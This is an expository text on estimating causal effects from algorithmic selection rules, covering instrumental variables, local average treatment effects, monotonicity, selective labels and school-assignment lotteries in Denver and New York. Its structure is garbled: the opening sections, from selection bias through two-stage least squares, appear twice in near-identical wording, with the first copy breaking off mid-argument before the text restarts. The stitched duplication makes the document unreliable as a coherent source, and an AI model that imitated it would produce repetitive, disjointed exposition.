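# Estimating causal effects from exogenous variation in algorithmic selection rules

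## Selection bias and the logic of an instrument

Universities, banks, courts and hospitals use algorithms to decide whom to admit, lend to, release before trial or enrol in extra care. Such an algorithm relies on a selection rule, a function that turns a person's recorded features (such as grades, income or earlier arrests) into a decision or a probability of selection. Researchers who study these rules often want to know how selection affected people, such as whether a loan helped the borrower or a school place raised later earnings. Most of their methods come from econometrics, the branch of statistics developed for economic data. The main one uses an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is a source of variation in who gets selected that is unrelated to the reasons for selecting them. Economists have used instruments since the 1920s (Imbens, 2014, *Instrumental Variables*), but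 researchers began applying them to decisions made by software much more recently.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Suppose the outcome for applicants to a training programme is their monthly earnings five years later, in thousands of dollars. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), where Y(1) is what they would earn if selected and Y(0) is what they would earn if rejected. The effect of selection on that applicant is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because each applicant is either selected or rejected and so only one of the two outcomes occurs.

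The obvious substitute is to compare the people the rule selected (D = 1) with those it rejected (D = 0). Adding and subtracting one term shows what this comparison contains:

$$E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y\mid D=0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]+\big(E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the average effect on the selected. The bracketed term is selection bias, the gap in earnings that would exist between the two groups even if the programme had never opened, and more data will not reduce it. The bias is positive when the rule selects promising people and negative when it selects the needy.

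Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, ask whether granting a startup's patent application makes the startup more inventive later. Startups with bigger research budgets or better scientists would file more patents in future whatever happened to the current application. They also tend to submit stronger applications, which examiners grant more often. A plain regression of later patents on the grant therefore overstates the grant's effect, because it includes some of the effect of these advantages.

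The notation implicitly assumes that one applicant's outcome does not depend on whether others get in. A programme big enough to flood the local labour market with trainees would violate this assumption. Imbens points to a job-training experiment in which researchers varied the programme's scale across labour markets, and the average effect changed substantially with the scale.

### A coin and two rules

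Now suppose a coin flip assigns each application to one of two selection rules. The generous rule selects 60% of its applicants, and the strict rule selects 40%. Five years later, applicants assigned to the generous rule earn 5.3 on average, and those assigned to the strict rule earn 5.1. Both averages include all applicants assigned to the rule, even those it rejected, as the method requires.

The coin made the two groups alike at the start, so the difference of 0.2 is the effect of facing the generous rule. But the choice of rule changed the decision for only 20 applicants in every 100. If those 20 account for the whole difference, each of them gained 1.0 on average:

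$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}=\frac{5.3-5.1}{0.6-0.4}=1.0$$

Here Z = 1 means that the coin chose the generous rule. The expression is the ratio estimator, and the coin is the instrument. A school lottery works on the same principle. One set of earnings that would produce these averages looks like this:

| Applicants | Share | Earnings under the generous rule | Earnings under the strict rule |
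|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules select them | 40% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Only the generous rule selects them | 20% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Neither rule selects them | 40% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 5.3 | 5.1 |

With a fair coin, those selected in this table earn 6.3 on average and those rejected earn 4.1. The naive comparison gives 2.2, more than twice the estimate from the coin. If selection raises earnings by 1.0 for everyone selected, the remaining 1.2 is selection bias.

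The effect of 1.0 applies only to the second row. It is a local average treatment effect, the average effect among those whose treatment the instrument changes. The coin did not change whether people in the first and third rows were selected, so it provides no information about how selection affects them.

### What has to hold

That calculation relies on four conditions. The first, relevance, requires the instrument to change the treatment. It is the easiest to check, and it holds here because the two rules selected 60% and 40% of applicants. The size of the change also matters because the estimate divides by it. With 10,000 applicants and a standard deviation of 2 for earnings, the standard error of the effect is about 0.2. If the rules selected 52% and 48% instead, the standard error would be about 1.0, as large as the effect.

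Independence requires the instrument to be unrelated to hidden causes of the outcome, if necessary after adjusting for recorded features. Assigning files to selection rules by a fair coin guarantees this, but a clerk who sends the more impressive files to the generous rule violates it.

The exclusion restriction requires the instrument to affect the outcome only through the treatment. Randomizing the instrument does not guarantee this, as Imbens and Angrist (1994) note in passing in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. Suppose the generous rule also returns its answers a month sooner, and the extra month of planning raises everyone's earnings by 0.1. Then half of the 0.2 difference in earnings comes from the earlier answers, and the true effect of treatment is 0.5. The ratio divides the bias in the earnings difference by the 0.2 difference in treatment rates,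 which multiplies it by five, and a weaker instrument would magnify it further.

*The Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model* (2025) restates the well-known result that these three conditions are enough to test whether there is any effect, or to put bounds on its size, but that estimating it as a single number requires a fourth assumption. Older work usually assumed that the effect is the same for everyone. Imbens and Angrist instead assumed monotonicity, which means that the instrument moves everyone's treatment in the same direction or not at all. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of the two economists' work, explains that this assumption lets effects differ between people and restricts only how the instrument moves the treatment.

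In the example, monotonicity means that the generous rule selects everyone the strict rule would have selected. Suppose instead that 30% of applicants would be selected only under the generous rule and 10% only under the strict rule. The selection rates still differ by 20 points. If selection is worth 2 to the first group and 4 to the second, average earnings differ by 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2, and the ratio is again 1.0, even though everyone whose selection depends on the coin would gain at least 2 from being selected. With effects of 1 and 3, the ratio would be zero. Imbens gives the general formula, in which people who move the wrong way ("defiers") have a negative weight, and notes that a few of them do little harm.

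How often monotonicity fails depends on who decides. Imbens and Angrist consider two officials who screen applicants for a social programme and admit at different rates. Monotonicity would require the more lenient official to accept everyone the stricter one would accept, which they think unlikely when admission rests on several criteria. They call the condition fundamentally untestable, and for human officials this is hard to dispute, since nobody can learn how the other official would have ruled. Software, however, is what D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls backtestable, meaning that an analyst can rerun it on cases already decided. Anyone who holds both rules can therefore run them on every application and count the applicants whom only the stricter rule would select. There will be none if the rules are two cut-offs on one score,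 but many if one rule leans on grades and the other on essays. In the second case, the analyst can look only at applicants whom the more lenient rule alone would select, and compare those assigned to each rule by coin toss.

### Two-stage least squares, and whom the answer is about

Researchers usually estimate the ratio with two-stage least squares, a regression method that uses only the part of selection predicted by the instrument. The first stage regresses selection on the instrument, which gives predictions of 0.4 for applicants under the strict rule and 0.6 for those under the generous one. The second stage regresses earnings on those predictions. Earnings rise by 0.2 as the prediction rises by 0.2, so the slope is 1.0, the same ratio as before.

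The regression form is useful when there are recorded features to adjust for, or more than two instrument values (say, five rules of rising generosity). Imbens and Angrist showed that with several values the method gives a weighted average of the local effects between neighbouring values, with non-negative weights that sum to one, provided that the conditions hold and that the first stage ranks the values in the order of their selection rates. When there are many instruments and each moves selection only a little, the estimate moves back towards the biased one that plain regression would give. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for errors of constant variance: the remaining bias is roughly the bias of plain regression divided by the expected F statistic of the first stage, which measures how strongly the instruments jointly predict selection. An expected F of 10 leaves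 about a tenth of the original bias.

Some critics think the local effect is the wrong thing to estimate. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who found it "hard to make any sense of", and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wondered whether researchers study this group out of real interest or because the mathematics makes it possible. The objection is serious because researchers cannot identify the group's members in ordinary data, and another instrument would pick out different people. Imbens replies that an instrument is a second-best tool. If a medical trial enrolled only men, he would report the result for men and say that the question about women remains open.

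For selection rules the defence is stronger than that, I think it is fair to say, in at least one common situation.

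## Selection bias and the logic of an instrument

Universities, banks, courts and hospitals use algorithms to decide whom to admit, lend to, release before trial or enrol in extra care. Such an algorithm relies on a selection rule, a function that turns a person's recorded features (grades, income, earlier arrests) into a decision or a probability of selection. Researchers who study these rules often want to know how selection affected people, such as whether a loan helped or a school place raised later earnings. Most of the methods come from econometrics, the branch of statistics developed for economic data. The main one is the instrumental variable, or instrument, a source of variation in selection that is unrelated to the reasons for it. Economists have used instruments since the 1920s (Imbens, 2014, *Instrumental Variables*), but researchers began applying them to algorithmic decisions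 much more recently.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

In a study of applicants to a training programme, the outcome might be monthly earnings five years later, in thousands of dollars. Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each applicant: Y(1), their earnings if selected, and Y(0), their earnings if rejected. The effect of selection on that applicant is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes this difference, because each applicant is either selected or rejected.

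The obvious substitute is to compare the people the rule selected (D = 1) with those it rejected (D = 0). Adding and subtracting one term shows what this comparison contains:

$$E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y\mid D=0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]+\big(E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the average effect on the people selected. The bracket is selection bias, the gap in earnings that would exist between the two groups even if the programme had never opened. More data will not shrink this bias, which is positive when the rule picks promising people and negative when it picks needy people.

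*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) considers, for example, whether getting a patent makes a startup more inventive later. Startups with bigger research budgets or better scientists would file more patents in future whatever happened to the current application. They also tend to submit stronger applications, which examiners grant more often. A plain regression of later patents on the grant therefore overstates the grant's effect, because the estimate includes some of the effect of budgets and scientists.

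The notation implicitly assumes that one applicant's outcome does not depend on whether others get in. A programme big enough to flood the local labour market with trainees would violate this assumption. Imbens points to a job-training experiment in which researchers varied the programme's scale across labour markets, and the average effect changed substantially with scale.

### A coin and two rules

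Now suppose a coin flip decides which of two rules handles each application. The generous rule selects 60% of its applicants, and the strict rule selects 40%. Five years later, applicants assigned to the generous rule earn 5.3 on average, and those assigned to the strict rule earn 5.1. Both averages cover all applicants assigned to each rule, including those rejected, as the method requires.

The coin made the two groups alike at the start, so the difference of 0.2 is the effect of facing the generous rule. But the choice of rule changed the decision for only 20 applicants in every 100. If those 20 account for the whole difference, they gained 1.0 each on average:

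$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}=\frac{5.3-5.1}{0.6-0.4}=1.0$$

Here Z = 1 means that the coin chose the generous rule. The expression is the ratio estimator, and the coin is the instrument. A school lottery works on the same principle. One set of earnings that would produce these averages looks like this:

| Applicants | Share | Earnings under the generous rule | Earnings under the strict rule |
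|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules select them | 40% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Only the generous rule selects them | 20% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Neither rule selects them | 40% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 5.3 | 5.1 |

With a fair coin, those selected in this table earn 6.3 on average and those rejected earn 4.1. The naive comparison therefore gives 2.2, more than twice the estimate from the coin. If selection raises earnings by 1.0 for everyone selected, the remaining 1.2 is selection bias.

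The 1.0 applies only to the second row. It is a local average treatment effect, the average effect among those whose treatment the instrument changes. The coin did not change selection in the first and third rows, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of selection there.

### What has to hold

That calculation relies on four conditions. Relevance requires the instrument to change the treatment, and it is the easiest to check. It holds here because the two rules select different shares, 60% and 40%. The size of this difference also matters because the estimate is divided by it. If there are 10,000 applicants and earnings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the effect is about 0.2. If the two rules selected 52% and 48% instead, the standard error would be about 1.0, as large as the effect.

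Independence requires the instrument to be unrelated to hidden causes of the outcome, after adjusting for recorded features if necessary. Assigning files to selection rules by a fair coin flip guarantees this, but independence fails if a clerk sends the more impressive files to the more generous rule.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Randomizing the instrument does not guarantee this, as Imbens and Angrist (1994) note in passing in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. Suppose the generous rule also returns its answers a month sooner, and the extra month of planning raises everyone's earnings by 0.1. Half of the 0.2 difference in earnings then comes from the earlier answers rather than from selection, and the true effect is 0.5. The ratio divides any such direct effect by the 0.2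 difference in treatment rates, which multiplies it by five, and a weaker instrument would magnify it more.

*The Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model* (2025) restates the well-known result that these three conditions are enough to test whether there is any effect, or to confine it to a range, but that finding its exact size requires a fourth assumption. One common choice is to assume that the effect is the same for everyone. Imbens and Angrist instead proposed monotonicity, the condition that the instrument moves everyone's treatment in the same direction or not at all. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of the two economists' work, explains that monotonicity restricts only how the instrument moves the treatment and lets effects differ between people.

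In the example, monotonicity means that the generous rule selects everyone the strict rule would have selected. Suppose instead that 30% of applicants would be selected only under the generous rule and 10% only under the strict rule. The selection rates still differ by 20 points. If selection raises earnings by 2 in the first group and 4 in the second, average earnings differ by 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2. The ratio is again 1.0, although selection raises earnings by at least 2 for everyone whose selection depends on the coin. With effects of 1 and 3, the ratio would be zero. Imbens gives the general formula, in which people who move the wrong way ("defiers") have a negative weight, and notes that a few defiers bias the estimate only slightly.

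Whether monotonicity has only a few violations depends on who makes the decisions. Imbens and Angrist consider two officials who screen applicants for a social programme and admit at different rates. Monotonicity would require the more lenient official to accept everyone the stricter one would accept, which Imbens and Angrist think is unlikely when admission rests on several criteria. They call the condition fundamentally untestable, and this seems right for human officials, since nobody can learn how the other official would have ruled.

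Two pieces of software are easier to check. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that an analyst can rerun an automated system on past cases, which no one can do with a loan officer. An analyst with both rules can therefore run each on every application and count the disagreements. If the rules are two cut-offs on one score, the stricter rule will never select an applicant whom the generous rule rejects. There will probably be many such applicants if one rule relies mainly on grades and the other on essays. The analyst can then keep only the applicants whom the generous rule alone would select, and compare them by the result of the coin toss.

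### Two-stage least squares, and whom the answer is about

In practice, researchers usually get the ratio from two-stage least squares, a regression method that uses only the part of the treatment that the instrument predicts. The first stage regresses selection on the instrument. Here it predicts 0.4 for applicants under the strict rule and 0.6 for those under the generous one. The second stage regresses earnings on those predictions. Earnings rise by 0.2 as the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the slope is 1.0, the same as before.

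The regression form is useful when there are recorded features to adjust for, or more than two instrument values (say, five rules of rising generosity). Imbens and Angrist showed that with several values the method can give a weighted average of the local effects between neighbouring values, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. However, when there are many instruments and each changes selection only a little, the estimate moves towards the biased comparison it should replace. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the remaining bias when errors have constant variance. It is roughly the bias of plain regression divided by the expected F statistic of the first stage, which measures how strongly the instruments jointly predict selection. An expected F of 10 therefore leaves about a tenth of the original bias.

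Some researchers think the local effect is the wrong thing to estimate. Imbens quotes the economist Deaton, who found it "hard to make any sense of", and Pearl, who wondered whether researchers study the group it applies to out of real interest or because the mathematics makes it possible. The objection has merit because researchers can't identify the group's members in ordinary data, and another instrument would pick out different people. Imbens replies that an instrument is a second-best tool. If a medical trial had enrolled only men, he would report the result for men and acknowledge its limits for the whole population.

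Selection rules sometimes allow a better defence. A programme that might replace its strict rule with the generous one needs to know about exactly the applicants in the second row of the table. A government that might close the programme altogether also needs to know about the applicants in the first row, and we can't estimate the effect on them from the coin toss.

### What is special about an algorithm

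Coins are rare in real institutions. Algorithms are common, and they share one useful property with coins. A loan officer may notice that an applicant spoke well, and let it count. A scoring program that receives eleven fields of a form has those eleven fields to work with and nothing else. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, turn this into a formal statement. Write X for the inputs, Z for the algorithm's recommendation, and D(1) and D(0) for the final decisions that would follow a positive and a negative recommendation. Then

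$$Z\perp\big(Y(1),Y(0),D(1),D(0)\big)\mid X$$

Among people with the same inputs, the recommendation is unrelated to any unobserved characteristics. The inputs themselves may be related to such characteristics. For example, applicants from richer families may well have more useful connections, which raise later earnings, so a comparison of rich and poor applicants would partly reflect those connections. But when applicants have identical inputs, the program computes the same selection probability for each of them, say 0.3. (This probability given recorded features is the propensity score.) A random number generator then determines which of them are recommended, regardless of their connections. Researchers usually have to argue that this kind of independence holds, but here it follows from how the program works.

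It follows only if the analyst has all the algorithm's inputs. *Bandits with Mean Bounds* (2020) analyses "confounded logs", where a decision-maker acts on the full context of each case but records only part of it. Such gaps can have ordinary causes. *A Unified Framework of Policy Learning for Contextual Bandit with Confounding Bias* (2023) mentions medical data that leave out a patient's condition and history to protect privacy. If the algorithm used the medical history and the log lacks it, two patients who look identical in the log may have had very different chances of treatment, for reasons that also affect their health. Comparing their outcomes would then bring back the selection bias from the loan officer example.

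When an officer can overrule the program, the final decision depends on whatever the officer noticed, so comparing people by that decision brings selection bias back. The recommendation is still as good as random given the inputs, so it can serve as an instrument for the decision. This approach can fail if the log records only the final decision, or if the recommendation affects the outcome other than through the decision, for instance because officers set higher interest rates for borrowers whom the program rated poorly.

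Deterministic rules are a harder problem. If a program selects everyone above a cut-off and no one below it, people with the same inputs all get the same decision, and every propensity score is 0 or 1. Independence holds trivially, but there is no one with the same inputs and a different decision to compare them with. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, show this with a toy system that always displays three items in the same order. To predict how another system would do, the standard method divides the new system's probability of each order by the old system's. This gives 0.1/1.0 for the displayed order but requires dividing by zero for the other five. They add that large commercial systems often run deterministically because randomising is inefficient and risky when there are a great many possible actions.

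Deterministic rules can still be used to estimate causal effects, because people just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same inputs but receive opposite decisions. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses this to evaluate such rules from people near the decision boundary. It finds these people with the approximate propensity score, which is the average selection probability in a shrinking neighbourhood of a person's features. The resulting estimates are for people near the boundary.

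### Three effects in one admissions office

"The effect of the algorithm" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is often no help with the others. Suppose a college scores applicants on mathematics and essays.

The effect of selection is what admission does to a student, compared with rejection. Everything above concerns this effect.

The effect of a feature, such as knowledge of mathematics, is how much a student's college grades would change if that feature changed. The causal coefficients, written θ*, measure this effect for each feature, and they are useful to a college that wants to reward preparation that improves college grades. An instrument for estimating them has to shift the feature itself, as might happen when a college announces a new scoring formula and applicants study accordingly. Deciding admissions by coin flip would not work, because it changes who gets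 in but not how much mathematics applicants know.

The effect of advice is the effect of an algorithm's prediction on the decisions of the person who reads it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, calls this algorithmic sensitivity and defines it as the effect on decisions of presenting a more favourable prediction rather than a less favourable one for the same individual. Because the outcome is the decision itself, this effect could be zero even if admission greatly benefited students, or large even if admission did not benefit them. If the college shows predictions at random, comparing decisions gives the effect. Using the random predictions as an instrument for admission again requires the exclusion restriction.

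### Outcomes seen only for the selected

So far, the rejected applicants' earnings could be looked up, but often there is no outcome on record for people who were rejected. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced the term "selective labels" for data that record the outcome only for those who were selected.

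D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the program rejected applicants whom the human loan officers had approved, its decisions were easy to check because the company had the applicants' repayment records. But there were no such records for applicants whom the program would have approved and the officers had refused. The company hoped to expand credit, and those were the cases that mattered for doing so.

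Selective labels can also create a correlation among the selected that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose a college has 100 applicants, half with high test scores and half highly motivated, with no relation between the two, so that each of the four combinations has 25 people. The college judges motivation from the essays and admits everyone with at least one of the two strengths, rejecting the 25 with neither. Among the 75 it admits, all 25 students with low scores are motivated, but only half of the 50 with high scores are, so test scores and motivation have a correlation of −0.5.

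Suppose a high test score adds 1 point to college grades and motivation adds 2. Admitted students with high scores get 1 point from the score and an average of 1 from motivation, while those with low scores get none from the score and 2 from motivation. The averages are equal, so a researcher using the college's own records would conclude that the test does not predict grades, and the college might drop it. This mistake comes from looking only at admitted students, which statisticians call conditioning on selection.

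If the college had kept its essay ratings, comparing admitted students with the same rating would give the right answer of 1. The problem is hard because hidden causes affect the decision without being recorded. In the special case where two admission rounds have proportional scoring weights, the hidden causes have the same average among the admitted students in both rounds, so they cancel when the rounds are compared. This result is known as local exogeneity.

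### A number or a range

An instrument can still help when labels are selective. Suppose the coin and the two rules from the earlier example now decide on loans. Of every 100 applicants, the generous rule lends to 60, of whom 45 repay. The strict rule lends to 40, of whom 34 repay. If the generous rule lends to everyone the strict rule would have lent to, its 20 extra borrowers account for the 11 extra repayments, a repayment rate of 55%. This is the ratio estimator again, with repaid loans per applicant as the outcome.

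A bank may want to know instead what share of all applicants would repay. The generous rule refused 40 of every 100 applicants. The share is 45% if none of those 40 would have repaid and 85% if all of them would have. More data from the same two rules would not narrow this range. Econometricians call a quantity point-identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its exact value. The repayment rate of the 20 extra borrowers is point-identified, but the data give only bounds on the share of all applicants who would repay.

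Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove the general version for any number of decision-makers randomly assigned to cases. Each decision-maker yields a range like the one above. The true value must lie in all of these ranges, so the analyst takes the highest lower end and the lowest upper end. The strict rule alone gives 34% to 94%, which contains the generous rule's range and so adds nothing. This always happens under monotonicity. Decision-makers who disagree in both directions can tighten the bounds, even though they invalidate the ratio.

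Narrowing the range to a single number requires an assumption about people whose outcomes were not observed. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a study of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) get exact answers by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that each of them had some chance of selection. In the loan example, where no features are recorded, this would mean that applicants who were refused would have repaid at the same rate as borrowers. Because a coin flip assigned applicants to the two rules, borrowers under both rules would then repay at the same rate. They actually repay at 75% under the generous rule and 85% under the strict one, so the assumption is false here. Chen and colleagues examine a different assumption, that the hidden traits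 that make a person's selection depend on the decision-maker are uncorrelated with the outcome. The 55% repayment rate would then hold for all applicants, which would imply that only 10 of the 40 whom both rules refused would have repaid. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption very strong and often implausible.

A flu study that Imbens reanalyses shows how far apart the two kinds of answer can be. Researchers sent a random selection of doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Among the 2,861 patients, the letter raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 percentage points and lowered the rate of flu-related hospital stays by 1.5 points. Dividing the second effect by the first gives −0.125, an estimated fall of 12.5 percentage points in the risk of a hospital stay (standard error 9) for the 12% of patients who got the vaccine because of the letter. For all patients, the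 same data and conditions allow anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 64.

Classifiers trained with such a range can predict better than classifiers trained with an unreliable exact estimate. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known repayment, simulated ten loan officers, and hid the outcomes of the applicants these officers refused. They then trained one set of classifiers with the exact formula and another to do well in the worst case the bounds allow. The second set predicted repayment more accurately, even in simulations where the assumption behind the exact formula was true. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate.

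## School places assigned by lottery and cut-off score

Many city school districts assign places with a central algorithm, which often chooses among applicants by lottery when a school has more applicants than seats. This is close to the coin toss of the previous section, except that the lottery affects only some students' offers, and which students it affects depends on the schools their families listed.

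### Deferred acceptance

Most of these districts use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Gale and Shapley introduced it for college admissions in 1962, and Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez adapted it to schools in 2003 (*Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities*, 2026). The procedure needs each family's ranked list of schools, each school's priorities for certain groups (such as siblings of current pupils), and a tie-breaker for students with the same priority. Here the tie-breaker is a random number between 0 and 1, and lower numbers are better.

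1. Every student applies to the first school on their list. Each school sorts its applicants by priority and then by lottery number. It provisionally keeps as many as it has seats for and rejects the rest.
2. Every rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Each school sorts these new applicants together with the ones it kept, and again keeps only as many as it can seat. A student who held a seat after the first round can lose it now.
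3. The second step repeats until there are no new applications. The provisional places then become offers.

Families gain nothing by listing schools in an order other than their true preference. Each full school ends up with a cut-off, the priority and lottery number of the last student it admitted. Each student gets the highest school on their list whose cut-off they clear.

### Students with the same chance

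Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues (2017), in *Research Design Meets Market Design*, used this procedure to study charter schools in Denver. Charter schools are public schools that operate more independently than traditional ones, and many have longer school days. About 91% of the applicants who got a charter offer had listed a charter school first, compared with 28% of those who got none. Because the two groups differed in these preferences and in ethnicity, comparing their later test scores would introduce selection bias.

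Students with identical school lists and priorities have equal chances of an offer at each school. If two such students swapped lottery numbers, they would swap offers and nobody else's offer would change. But few students have an exact match, so comparing only students with identical applications discards most of the data.

Students with different applications can have the same chance of a seat at a school. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give an example with five students and three schools, *a*, *b* and *c*, which have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 list *a* and then *b*, student 3 lists only *a*, student 4 lists *c* and then *a*, and student 5 lists only *c*. Student 2 has priority at *b* and student 5 has priority at *c*. No two students have the same combination of choices and priorities, but students 1 to 4 each have a 1/4 chance of the seat at *a*. This is because student 5 always takes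 the seat at *c*, so student 4 always moves on to *a* and competes there on equal terms with students 1, 2 and 3.

Comparing students with the same chance of an offer, called the propensity score, removes the bias from their school choices. Suppose 400 students each have a 1/4 chance of a charter offer, and 100 of them have highly educated parents. About 25 of those 100 will get an offer, as will about 75 of the other 300. Children of highly educated parents then make up about a quarter of both the students with offers and those without. The same argument applies to any characteristic that the lottery cannot change, including ones that researchers don't observe.

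### Computing the chance

One way to find each student's chance of an offer is to rerun the algorithm many times with new lottery numbers and count the offers. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reran it a million times for each year of Denver data. They also derived a formula for this chance, which shows where the randomness comes from.

Suppose a student lists school B first and school A second, with no special priority at either. B admits lottery numbers up to 1/3, and A admits numbers up to 1/2. If both schools use the same number, the student gets B with a number up to 1/3 and A with a number between 1/3 and 1/2, so the chance of A is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If each school draws its own number, the student misses B with probability 2/3 and then clears A's cut-off with probability 1/2, so the chance of A is 1/3. The chance is lower with a common number because a student who missed B must have a number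 above 1/3, and only a quarter of those numbers are within A's cut-off.

In general, with a common number and no priorities, the chance of an offer from school *s* is

$$p_s=\max\{0,\ \tau_s-m\}$$

where τ_s is the cut-off at *s* and *m* is the highest cut-off among the schools the student prefers to *s* (zero if there are none). Only the highest one matters, because a student who misses it has also missed all the lower ones. The table adds a third school, C, which admits numbers up to 1/4.

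| Student's list | Chance of A, common number | Chance of A, separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, then A | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C, then B, then A | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, then A, with a priority that guarantees a seat at A | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With a common number, the students in the second and third rows can go into one comparison group although their lists differ.

The formula treats cut-offs as fixed, which is accurate only when there are many applicants. In a small market, one student's lottery number can move a cut-off. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues describe a market of four students, two of whom have chances of 1/12 and 1/24 at the same school. When they enlarge the market by replicating it many times, both chances approach 1/12. In the Denver data, the formula and the million reruns led to nearly the same estimates.

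### Charter schools in Denver

Denver families could list up to five schools, and the district used a single lottery number for each student. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues studied applicants to grades 4 to 10 for the school years starting in 2012 and 2013. Of about 22,300 applicants, 10,203 listed at least one charter school, and 3,466 of those had a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of getting a charter offer. The other charter applicants were certain to get an offer or certain not to, so the lottery provides no information about them.

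In a check that students with and without offers were alike, grouping students by their chance of an offer made it possible to use 2,445 of them, compared with only 464 under exact matching. Grouping by chance also brought in more schools. Earlier researchers had often looked only at whether students won a place at their first choice, but in the 2013 data, 15 of Denver's charter schools had no first-choice applicants whose offers were random. One school in the STRIVE network had 147 seats and made only 112 offers, so it rejected no one in its own lottery. But for 116 of its applicants, getting a seat there was still a matter of chance, because it depended on lotteries at schools they had ranked higher.

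The first-choice method had more students in the final analysis than the new method (2,222 against 2,099). But many students who lost at their first choice got an offer from another charter school, so winning had less effect on whether a student attended one. The first-choice method would have needed a sample 64% larger to estimate the effect on mathematics as precisely as the new method did.

An offer raised charter enrolment by 44 percentage points. About 31% of students without an offer enrolled in a charter school anyway, mostly by applying directly in a later round, and about 75% of those with an offer did so. Two-stage least squares, with the offer as the instrument, gave the following effects of attending a charter school on tests taken the next spring:

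| Subject | Effect in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Reading | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Writing | 0.30 | 0.06 |

A plain regression put the mathematics effect at only 0.23, even with controls for earlier test scores. Two-stage least squares gave the same estimate with offers as the instrument but no adjustment for students' differing chances of getting an offer. A lottery somewhere in the system is therefore not enough for a valid estimate.

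The gains were also concentrated in schools belonging to three charter networks, which raised mathematics scores by 0.44. The estimate for the other charter schools was −0.09 (standard error 0.17), too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

### Test-score cut-offs in New York

New York City uses deferred acceptance for its high schools, but only some of them break ties by lottery. "Screened" schools rank applicants by test scores, grades, interviews or auditions. These rankings are not random, and students with high scores tend to do well wherever they go. *Breaking Ties* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2022) extended the Denver method to this mixed system.

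The researchers use the fact that students just above and just below a cut-off are very similar. In a 2021 draft of the study, they argue that if the distribution of scores is smooth, it is almost flat within a narrow enough window around the cut-off, so a student in the window is about equally likely to land on either side. They therefore give everyone in the window a 1/2 chance of qualifying. They treat students well clear of the cut-off as certain to qualify, and students well short of it as certain to miss.

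These probabilities of 1/2 are multiplied by the lottery chances. Suppose school B in the earlier example is screened, and the student's score is close to its cut-off. The student misses B with probability 1/2 and then wins the lottery at A with probability 1/2, so the chance of a place at A is 1/4. A student close to the cut-offs of two preferred schools that rank applicants separately would miss both with probability 1/4.

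In practice the window has some width, so students at its top still have better scores than students at its bottom. The researchers adjust for this by fitting a straight line on each side of the cut-off. Two standard ways of choosing the width, which gave averages of 131 and 38 students per window, produced similar results. Using the estimated chance pooled many applicants with different lists and priorities. In 2014, 52,208 applicants had 47,153 different combinations of lists and priorities, but only 1,843 different values of the estimated chance.

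From 2007 to 2013 the city graded its high schools from A to F, mainly on achievement and progress. Students at Grade A schools had better results, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues asked how much of the difference the schools had caused. About 130,000 applicants over three years listed a Grade A school, and 32,866 of them had an uncertain chance of an offer. An offer raised the share who ever enrolled in a Grade A school by 65 percentage points. It also added 1.8 years of Grade A schooling before students took the SAT, a college admission test with sections scored from 200 to 800.

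| Outcome | Plain regression | Offer as instrument (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics, points per year enrolled | 7.4 | 2.0 (0.7) |
| SAT reading, points per year enrolled | 5.9 | 0.2 (0.6) |
| Graduation, percentage points | 2.4 | 2.9 (1.0) |
| Prepared for college and career, percentage points | 10.1 | 8.5 (1.4) |
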